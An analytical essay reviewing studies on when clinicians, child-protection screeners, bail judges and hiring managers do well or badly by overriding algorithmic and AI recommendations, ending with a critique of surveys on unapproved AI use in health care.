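The trial is good evidence that letting doctors override alerts protects some patients, even for an interaction that experts take seriously. It doesn't show that the block did more harm than good, because nobody counted how many patients bled in each group, and a few prevented haemorrhages could outweigh four delays that apparently hurt no one. A better design, which the trial didn't test, might let the doctor proceed at once and have a pharmacist review the order within the hour.

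### From fixed rules to learned models

All of these alerts follow rules that people wrote, such as a warning whenever two named drugs appear on the same list. A learned model instead finds patterns in past data and can use the patient's whole record. It could leave out many of the alerts that Erlangen's pharmacists found irrelevant, such as potassium warnings for patients with normal potassium.

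If alerts improved but doctors kept rejecting relevant and irrelevant ones at the same rates, a smaller share of their overrides would be appropriate, as in the invented example of 1,000 recommendations. In Seoul, 96% of overrides rejected an irrelevant alert. If a new model cut the irrelevant alerts to 28, the same number as the relevant ones, that share would fall to about 64%. Doctors would probably become more selective as the alerts improved, as the intensive care doctors were with alerts about older patients, but they might not adjust fully. High appropriateness scores with bad alerts are therefore weak evidence that doctors will be right to reject a good model's advice.

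A drug alert also appears after the doctor has chosen a drug, so she already has a decision to defend. A language model that suggests the diagnosis or drafts the prescription can influence her before she decides, and she may accept too many of its suggestions even if she used to reject too many alerts. Researchers have to measure directly how clinicians respond to such models.

Doctors can also learn which fixed rules to distrust, because a bad rule goes wrong in the same way each time. A pharmacist who has seen the laxative warning once will recognise it the next day, and the hospital can switch it off. A learned model may be wrong about one patient and right about a similar one, so its errors are harder to recognise and remove. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that model uncertainty and doubts about trust and accountability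 also affect how staff respond to AI-supported alerts.

The reviewers would also have a harder job. They can check a warning about warfarin and Bactrim against a guideline, but they have no guideline for whether a doctor should act on a model's estimate that a patient has a 14% risk of deteriorating. They would have to rely more on what happened to the patient afterwards, and a patient who did well after an override may just have been lucky.

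## Do clinicians catch the errors of newer AI?

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomised trial of whether AI Consult, Penda Health's tool for checking clinicians' notes and decisions, helps patients. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They gave the tool to 52 randomly chosen clinical officers, while another 51 used the same record system without it.

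The researchers counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or more specialised care, or came to harm, for example through a missed diagnosis. This happened to 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but that difference could be due to chance. The estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

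The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, because the researchers had designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so better decisions may barely change their outcomes. Clinicians may also have turned down too much good advice, which could help explain the null result.

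### A thousand red alerts

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts. They rated the quality of the advice and judged whether the clinician had followed it and whether that decision was justified. The table shows how clinicians responded to the advice, grouped by its quality rating.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
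| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 195 | 573 | 232 |

Clinicians refused 17 of the 42 unsafe pieces of advice (40%) and 206 of the 918 safe ones (22%). So they could somewhat tell the two apart, but not consistently, since they refused definitely safe advice more often than mostly safe advice.

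Because so little of the advice was unsafe, the clinicians rejected about 12 safe pieces for every unsafe one. Their refusals helped patients overall only if rejecting a piece of unsafe advice averted at least 12 times the harm done by rejecting a piece of safe advice. Even if their 232 refusals had included all 42 unsafe pieces and all 40 neutral ones, the other 150 would have been of safe advice, and the required ratio would still have been about 3.6.

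These ratios assume that refusing neutral advice makes no difference and that refusing safe advice always leaves the patient worse off. A ratio of 12 is possible, since a dangerous drug can kill and many safe suggestions would have changed little. But red alerts were meant for critical problems, so ignoring a good one could also do serious harm, and nobody measured the harm in either case.

Clinicians may also have caught errors in advice they partly followed. A clinician who left out a dangerous drug but took the rest of the advice would be counted in the middle column. If all 16 unsafe pieces of advice in that column were caught this way, the ratio would fall to about 6. However, clinicians also followed only part of 532 safe pieces of advice, and they may have left out something useful.

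The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified, including 214 of the 232 refusals and 487 of the 573 decisions to follow advice in part, but only 15 of the 195 decisions to follow it in full. These verdicts add limited information, because the physicians on the panel seem to have judged each decision mainly by whether they liked the advice. Clinicians followed safe advice in full 180 times, and the panel judged exactly 180 decisions to follow advice in full to be justified. Clinicians refused unsafe advice 17 times, and the panel judged 18 refusals justified. The panel also had no way to see from a record that a patient could not afford a test or had already refused it.

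Clinicians appear to have done worse in an earlier review. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, examined 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians still had to press a button to get advice. Reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 of them. Clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of those visits, partly adopted it in 42, and did not act on it in 48. By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice, which would mean that they did worse than chance at telling the two apart.

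That conclusion is too strong. The researchers later audited the 37 recommendations that raised major safety concerns and found that in many of them the tool had endorsed a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then kept that plan was counted as having followed harmful advice, though the original mistake was hers. Some of the tool's other errors were easy for local staff to spot. It read "FGC", which Penda's clinicians use for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

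### Errors planted on purpose

Experimenters who plant errors in AI advice know which advice is wrong, whereas reviewers of ordinary use have to decide that afterwards. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians saw the recommendations unaltered, and the rest saw versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

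Physicians offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered the flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

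But the trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT. Physicians given flawed advice did 14 points worse than those given good advice, and part of that gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from flawed advice. The gap is good evidence that trained physicians do not catch every planted error, but it doesn't show how much worse flawed advice was than no advice.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source does this. They have a good point, because Qazi and colleagues did not test whether physicians would have resisted the same errors from a colleague or textbook. The comparison matters if doctors who refuse an AI tool ask colleagues instead, since colleagues make mistakes too. It matters less to a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors will catch the tool's errors, because those errors can reach patients even if AI is no more persuasive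 than other sources.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a traffic light for each case, based on the judgments of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other. Physicians caught more errors when they were shown where to look, but the other models had helped find them. Errors planted in one model's answer are also easier for other models to notice than mistakes they would all make.

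### What radiologists did

Some of the best-known earlier experiments tested radiologists. In one by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

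| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The actual catch rate is a little higher than these figures, because a radiologist who rejected the wrong rating but chose another wrong one also counts as incorrect. Ten correct suggestions in a row may also have made the radiologists less watchful than they would be with a tool that had already made a mistake.

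Explanations do not always help clinicians catch AI errors, even though they let a doctor check the reasoning as well as the answer. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Newer results with language models are more encouraging for doctors than for the public. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study in which people diagnosed skin conditions from images. When the AI was wrong, its diagnosis alone lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6%, and adding a written explanation increased the loss to 21.1%. Primary care physicians were much harder to persuade when an explanation conflicted with their own judgment.

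### Disagreeing with a tool that is usually right

Citations may be more persuasive than explanations, because they point to an authority outside the model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and links each answer to guidelines, textbooks or case reports. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions alone, saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported CORA's answers, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

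Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they were right at first and CORA was wrong. They did so much less often when they thought a source supported CORA's error (8 of 23 cases) than when they did not (23 of 25).

It was reasonable for physicians to give weight to the sources. When most physicians rating a question thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. A doctor who relies on citations will usually do well, but will be least likely to catch an error that comes with a convincing source.

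The physicians also refused a lot of good advice. They did not switch in 61 of the 171 cases where they were wrong at first and CORA was right, while their refusals preserved 31 right answers. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA's accuracy works out to 87.5%, so someone who accepted all its answers would probably have scored higher than the physicians' 82.6%.

Other clinicians have been much less willing to change their answers. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing AI advice. The dermatologists kept a correct answer against wrong advice 86% of the time, but corrected a wrong answer after right advice only 10% of the time. The AI improved their accuracy by one percentage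 point. Measuring only how often they resisted wrong advice would overstate how well they used the AI.

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians recruited through a paid survey panel each judged 21 recommendations for invented patients. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. Participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them.

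The next table compares these studies with AI Consult's red alerts. The last column shows how many pieces of right advice clinicians rejected for each piece of wrong advice they rejected. For the rejections to prevent as much harm as they cause, accepting a piece of wrong advice must do that many times as much harm as rejecting a piece of right advice.

| Study | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Right rejected per wrong rejected |
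|---|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues, red alerts | 17 of 42 (40%) | 206 of 918 (22%) | 12.1 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 31 of 48 (65%) | 61 of 171 (36%) | 2.0 |
| Küper and colleagues | 487 of 569 (86%) | 1,245 of 1,384 (90%) | 2.6 |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 374 of 748 (50%) | 112 of 680 (16%) | 0.3 |

The percentages are not fully comparable. The two dermatology studies count only cases in which either the doctor's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both, while the other two studies count all the advice.

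Clinicians rejected more wrong advice than right advice only in the study of nurses, because the researchers made more than half the advice wrong. If the same participants had received AI Consult's mix of 42 unsafe and 918 safe alerts, and rejected each kind at the same rates as in the study, they would have turned down about seven safe alerts for every unsafe one. Researchers plant many errors to have enough to study, which makes refusal look more useful than it would be with a tool that is seldom wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where a quarter of the advice was wrong, participants overrode right advice about twice as often as wrong advice.

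### Do sceptics catch more errors?

Nobody has shown that clinicians who distrust AI check its advice more carefully. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025 and found none that tested whether clinicians' prior attitudes to AI affected how well they performed with it. Two studies found that clinicians with negative attitudes agreed with AI less often, but they may have rejected more correct advice as well as more wrong advice.

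Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists relied more on the AI if they were more inclined to trust technology, and less if they were more experienced. Relying on it less could also raise both the catch rate and the false rejection rate. Choudhury and colleagues found that participants who wanted to use AI in their work trusted its recommendations more, but this doesn't show which recommendations they rejected.

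A clinician who is sceptical of AI can catch more of its errors than a trusting colleague and still do worse overall, because she may also reject more correct advice. Suppose the sceptic rejects 70% of wrong recommendations and 40% of right ones, while the colleague rejects 40% and 10%. Suppose also that rejecting right advice does as much harm as accepting wrong advice. If 500 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the two do equally well, because each rejects 150 more wrong recommendations than right ones. If only 100 are wrong, the sceptic rejects 290 more right recommendations than wrong ones, and the colleague only 50 more. To find out whether real sceptics are better at telling good advice from bad, researchers would need to measure clinicians' attitudes first and then report how often sceptical and trusting clinicians reject wrong and right advice.

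The evidence that expertise helps is better. Two studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice, and a third found the same for more self-confident clinicians. The radiologists who rated mammograms showed the same pattern. But experts may also gain less from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from a language model improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists.

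Clinicians can also be confident without being expert. Some clinicians at Penda's clinics did not consult the early version of AI Consult because they felt sure they could handle the patient's problem, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. Nobody knows how many of them were right, because they never saw the advice it would have given.

### What a more accurate model changes

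As a tool improves, each refusal of its advice is more likely to be a mistake. Suppose clinicians keep rejecting 40% of wrong advice and 22% of right advice, as they did with AI Consult's red alerts. If a fifth of the advice is wrong, their refusals prevent more harm than they cause only if accepting a wrong piece does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That threshold rises to about 5 times if a tenth of the advice is wrong, and to about 55 times if 1% is wrong.

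AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have far surpassed. According to Medical Economics, a JAMA essay published in August 2026 cites studies in which AI systems outperformed physicians in simulated examinations and at diagnosing complex cases.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI with such a lead is right in 80% of cases, a physician is right in 50%, and whether one is right has nothing to do with whether the other is. Only the AI would be right in 40% of cases, and only the physician in 10%. If she kept her own diagnosis whenever they disagreed, she would reject a correct answer four times as often as she would correct an AI error. If both tend to miss the same cases, which is likely, the odds favour the AI even more.

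Simulated cases can favour the AI. They tend to supply clear and accurate information, whereas a real patient may be confused or a nurse may have put the blood pressure cuff on badly. A generalist with a very hard case in practice would also usually call a specialist. Even a correct diagnosis does not guarantee that the patient gets better. The panel judged that clinicians with AI Consult wrote more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans than colleagues without it, but the trial did not show that the tool improved patients' outcomes.

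For these reasons, an AI's lead over physicians could be much smaller with real patients than in simulations. But as long as the AI keeps some lead, and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, physicians who reject its advice every time they disagree with it will do more harm than good.

Some even question whether doctors should review the advice at all. The JAMA essay argued that where AI alone consistently does better than people alone, it also does better than people and AI together. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues offers some support. Physicians who worked with AI made better diagnoses than those using conventional resources, according to *AI Consilium*, but the combination did not clearly beat the AI alone.

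These averages don't settle the question, because a tool that is excellent overall can still fail badly in one hospital after a software change or during an outbreak of a new disease. If no one reviews the tool's advice, the hospital might not notice for weeks. Doctors who do review it might also be slow to notice. After a tool has been right for months, they have good reason to trust it more, and they may catch a smaller share of its errors just as the remaining ones become harder to see.

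Refusal can still help patients when a clinician has information that the model lacks. Adam Hart refused to give fluids in the Nevada emergency department because he had seen a dialysis catheter, and his reason would have been just as good if the sepsis software had been right 99% of the time. But such refusals have to be very selective. If 1% of a tool's advice is wrong, and rejecting good advice does as much harm as following bad advice, clinicians who catch 40% of the tool's errors do more harm than good if they reject more than about one in 250 pieces of its good advice. Clinicians in the Nairobi trial rejected more than one in five.

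## What overrides achieve in child protection, courts and hiring

Child protection agencies, courts and employers have used software to score people for years, and they keep records of what it advised, what staff decided and what happened next. The tools in these studies predate language models and turn a file or a questionnaire into a score or a colour. But their users had to decide whether to follow the advice, as did the Nairobi clinicians who refused AI Consult's red alerts. In one American county, a software fault showed staff wrong scores in real cases, which tested their judgment.

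### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners take reports of child abuse and neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to give each report a score from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely the children are to be removed from their home or reported again. If the estimated risk of removal is high enough, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval to override it.

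Some time after the launch, the county discovered that faulty database queries had returned zeros for some facts about families. Screeners had been seeing wrong scores, though most were only slightly off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the scores the tool should have shown. If screeners had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated families whose score should have been higher as often as other families with the same displayed score.

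Among families whose displayed score was 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Their extra suspicion seems to have been justified. After investigators visited, the agency accepted for services more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They discounted inflated scores only in the top band, where they investigated 57% of the families that the tool had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, compared with 66% of all families marked that way. They therefore rejected 43% of the wrong markings (the catch rate) and at most 34% of the correct ones (the false rejection rate). The gap is modest, though each rejection needed a supervisor's approval.

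Screeners who ignored the tool would also have seemed to catch its errors, because they would have gone by the facts of the case. De-Arteaga and colleagues found some evidence that screeners didn't ignore it. After the tool arrived, they investigated more of the highest-risk families and fewer of the low-risk ones, while the overall share stayed at around 45%. Among families whose correct score made investigation mandatory, the share rose from 58% to 71%. That share was about the same whether the displayed score was correct or far too low, so the displayed score can't explain all of the rise. The tool may have changed how screeners worked in some other way.

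De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners could still open the records behind the score, and that they had learned to make these decisions without a score. Screeners who started after 2016 never had that practice and might not do as well.

### Overrides and race

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied how the screeners' decisions affected racial disparities in the same county. After the county sent corrected data, they repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table compares the share of children whose cases screeners investigated with the share if the county had investigated every child the tool rated as high risk.

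| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The overrides stopped the tool from more than doubling the gap between Black and white children, but they hardly reduced the gap that existed before the tool. Following the tool alone would also have meant investigating about 59% of Black and white children combined, compared with 47% under the screeners, which accounts for some of the difference between the tool's gap and the screeners'.

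The figures don't show whether the overrides made children safer. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict. With the corrected data, it was 2 points less accurate than they were. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which was better.

### A trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) measured children's outcomes in a trial in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The score summarised the family's history but left out the new allegation, and workers did not have to follow it. The trial covered 4,681 children between November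 2020 and March 2022.

Children whose teams had the score went to hospital with injuries 21% less often, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit also fell, and that result narrowly met the standard.

The teams achieved this by getting better at choosing which children not to investigate. They weren't simply obeying the score, since they investigated high-scoring children no more often than teams without it. Among children with the top score of 20 whom the team did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average on the index without the tool, and 0.1 with it. Teams with the score also wrote more in their notes about custody, siblings and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills suggest that having the score saved teams from searching through the history and left them more attention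 for the new allegation. Something similar could explain why Allegheny's screeners improved even when the score they saw was wrong.

The law did not allow a trial in which the score alone decided whom to investigate, so Grimon and Mills simulated one. They used the algorithm to rank the children whose teams had no score, and supposed that the county investigated the riskiest 30%, about the same share as the teams did. They used the child's real outcome where the simulated and real decisions agreed, and otherwise made assumptions that favoured the algorithm, for example that children it passed over would have been just as well off without the visit they got. Under realistic assumptions about how much a visit helps, teams with the score still did slightly better than the simulated algorithm, but the difference could be due to chance. The simulation therefore gives no reason to take the decision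 away from the workers.

The trial is stronger evidence against rejecting such a tool altogether, as some US states have done for fear of bias. If the estimates are right, more children in this county would have been injured without the tool. Rejecting it might not have made the system fairer either. Teams investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children when they didn't have the score, but at similar rates when they did, although the study included only about 170 Black children.

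### Judges who overruled a risk score

Bail judges have done much worse when overriding software. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. Software rated each defendant's risk of missing court or facing a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of 37,855 cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention.

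Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers relied on the court's rota. Cases go to whichever judge is on duty, so judges who work similar shifts see similar defendants. Some judges release more than 95% of them, so the researchers had to extend the trend across judges only slightly to estimate what would happen if the court released everyone. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how much misconduct there would have been at any release rate if the court had followed the algorithm. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges did not look worse just for releasing more people.

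The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that about 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. Those figures imply a rate of about 9% among the people the judges detained, though the margin of error is wide. The judges may therefore have detained safer people than they released.

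Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only new violent offences and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. These checks matter because a judge might reasonably care more about violence than about missed hearings.

The data don't reliably show which judges make up the 10% who beat the algorithm. The researchers therefore compared judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with all the others. The stronger group overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker one, and treated the facts the algorithm used in much the same way. The groups differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the stronger judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. The stronger judges also set cash bail less often, required supervision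 or treatment more often, and were less likely to be former police officers.

Weaker judges also overreacted to bad news. When police arrested an unrelated defendant for a serious violent crime while he was on release, these judges cut their release rate by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges hardly changed theirs.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict this. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes how a judge decided whether to require cash bail, with a risk recommendation shown in randomly chosen cases. The judge and the recommendation disagreed in about 30% of 1,891 cases, and seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Nobody knows how people on cash bail would have behaved without it, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results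 that the recommendations alone could have produced. They found that the recommendations would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. These results are interim, and Grimon and Mills note that an earlier analysis of the trial covered only one judge.

The two studies can be reconciled because they treated the algorithm's threshold differently. Angelova and colleagues adjusted it to match each judge's release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues used the original recommendations, which were stricter than the judge. An algorithm can rank defendants by risk better than a judge and still recommend detaining too many of them. The Dane County judge may have been correcting an overly strict threshold, which takes no special skill at distinguishing riskier defendants from safer ones.

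### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call centre work. Half the workers left within about 99 days, which was expensive because they spent their first weeks in paid training. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Workers stayed about 25% longer once managers had the results, so the test contained useful information.

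Managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Managers made 22% of the possible exceptions.

The companies never hired the same group of applicants both with and without exceptions to the test, so Hoffman and colleagues compared managers. Managers who went against the test more often ended up with workers who left sooner, even after the researchers accounted for differences in the applicants' scores. If managers had made exceptions only when an interview told them something useful, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers. The researchers could also measure output per hour at some companies, and found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity.

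The data record hires but not job offers, which weakens this comparison. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one declined an offer would seem to have overruled the test. Bad workplaces could therefore show both apparent overrides and early departures, because good applicants refuse the job and workers quit early. The researchers compared managers at the same location, which reduced this problem but didn't remove it. Their result also concerns managers who made many exceptions, and some individual exceptions may have been good.

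### When discretion helps

The professionals who did best had relevant information that the software lacked. Allegheny's screeners had heard the call, and Colorado's teams had the new allegation. The bail judges had much less to add. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. But extra information is not enough. The hiring managers had interviews and CVs, but those who relied on them most to overrule the test hired people who left sooner.

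Whether an override helps also depends on how easy the error is to see. In Allegheny, the fault could make a family with a long history look as if it had none, and anyone who opened the file could see the mistake. A bail score, like a model's estimate of a patient's risk, can't be checked that way. Nothing in the file shows which of 100 similar defendants will offend, so a judge who thinks she has spotted an error in a score is usually guessing.

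Feedback probably matters too, although none of these studies varied it. A judge may hear about a crime by someone she released, but she never learns that someone she detained would have behaved well, so the only mistakes she hears about are releases, which pushes her towards detaining more people. The recruiters in the hiring study probably did not supervise the people they hired, and may not have noticed who quit. Allegheny's screeners had so little information about the tool that they made a game of working out how it behaved, according to research cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). They could still catch bad scores because they could check the family's records without waiting to see what happened to the child.

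Public pressure does not seem to make up for poor feedback. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. In Kentucky, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences a judge faces for a decision, for instance because the judge can point to the recommendation if a release goes wrong. If so, some overrides and some agreement depend on who will get the blame, and are weak evidence of whether the advice was good.

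### What language models change

A language model could read the caller's account, which the Allegheny and Colorado scores left out. Workers would then lose much of the advantage that made their disagreement with those scores useful, and what remained would mainly be information nobody had written down. Omissions in the model's summaries could also be harder to spot than Allegheny's zeros.

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model on the Dane County cases, and it did worse than the judge. They tested it as a replacement for the judge, so the result doesn't show how well a judge would overrule a model. The model also dates from 2025 or earlier.

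The Colorado agency limited the information the tool used, partly to remind workers that their own expertise still counted. Grimon and Mills suggest that this could be essential where people make the final decision. The limit does little harm if the software would have used the extra information poorly. With a strong model, it could mean accepting a less accurate score so that workers have something to add, and the trial did not test whether children would be better off that way.

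## Do refusals and bans push people to unapproved AI?

Agencies and courts keep records of overrides, but not of what staff ask chatbots on their own phones, so most evidence on unapproved AI use comes from asking people about it. Their answers show that unapproved use is common, but they are much weaker evidence that refusals or bans cause it.

### What the surveys count

Vendors paid for most of the surveys of health workers. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells an AI reference tool for clinicians, hired a polling firm to question 518 US health workers in December 2025, about half providers and half administrators. Pennic (2026), in *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI*, describes a survey for Imprivata, whose products control who can log in to hospital systems. Pogorelec (2026), in *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet*, covers one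 by Paubox, which sells secure email. The market research firm Black Book ran another, which Becker's Hospital Review summarises in *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare*. The largest study of other occupations is by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes its main results.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
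| Wolters Kluwer | 518 US health workers | Workers who have used an unapproved AI tool | 17% |
| Wolters Kluwer | The same workers | Workers who know of a colleague who has | About 40% |
| Black Book | 136 front-line staff | Staff who used a "generic" AI tool for work in the past month | 58% |
| Imprivata | 250 US health care leaders | Organisations where people deploy AI without IT approval at least occasionally | 72% |
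| Paubox | 151 health care leaders | Leaders who have found an AI-built tool handling patient data without IT knowing | 70% |
| Melbourne and KPMG | About 48,000 people | Workers who have used AI in ways that break their employer's rules | 44% |

Only the first row counts people who said they had used an unapproved tool themselves. The second figure is higher mainly because several people can know of the same user. If 17% of staff use unapproved tools, and each person knows what three randomly chosen colleagues do, then 43% of staff will know of at least one user. The two results agree, but someone who saw only the second might think unapproved use was more than twice as common as it is. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* adds the 17% to the 40% who had come across an unapproved tool but not used it, so about 70% of the people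 in that 57% had not used one.

Counting organisations rather than staff raises the figure further. If each of a hospital's 1,000 staff has a one in 200 chance of setting up an unapproved tool, the chance that at least one of them does so is over 99%. Imprivata's figure would also include a department that openly bought a product without asking IT. The qualifier "at least occasionally" matters too, but the headline of Gliadkovskaya's *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (2026) omits it. Paubox asked instead about the scripts and automations that staff write with AI coding assistants.

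Black Book's "generic" tools were ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, and a hospital may have bought licences for any of them, so some of the 58% were probably using a product their employer had paid for. Becker's Hospital Review still reported the figure as a sign that unapproved AI had gone mainstream. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI*, the full report on the company's own survey, cited that article for the share of staff using "generic, free AI tools", but the article does not say the tools were free. Black Book's survey had 136 respondents, so the 58% could also be off by about eight points in either direction.

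The same ambiguity affects the repeated surveys of British general practitioners by Charlotte Blease and colleagues. In each survey, they asked about 1,000 GPs whether they had used generative AI in clinical practice, and the share who said yes rose from 20% in 2024 to 25% in 2025. Those figures include any GPs who used a tool their practice had approved.

The 44% in the Melbourne and KPMG study is the share of employees who broke rules, not the share who used unapproved tools, so it may include people who pasted confidential data into an approved chatbot. The study also found that 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools their employer provided, so at least 12% used both. In a 2024 survey of 31,000 people by LinkedIn and Microsoft, which sells AI to employers, 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. That figure includes people whose employers did not mind.

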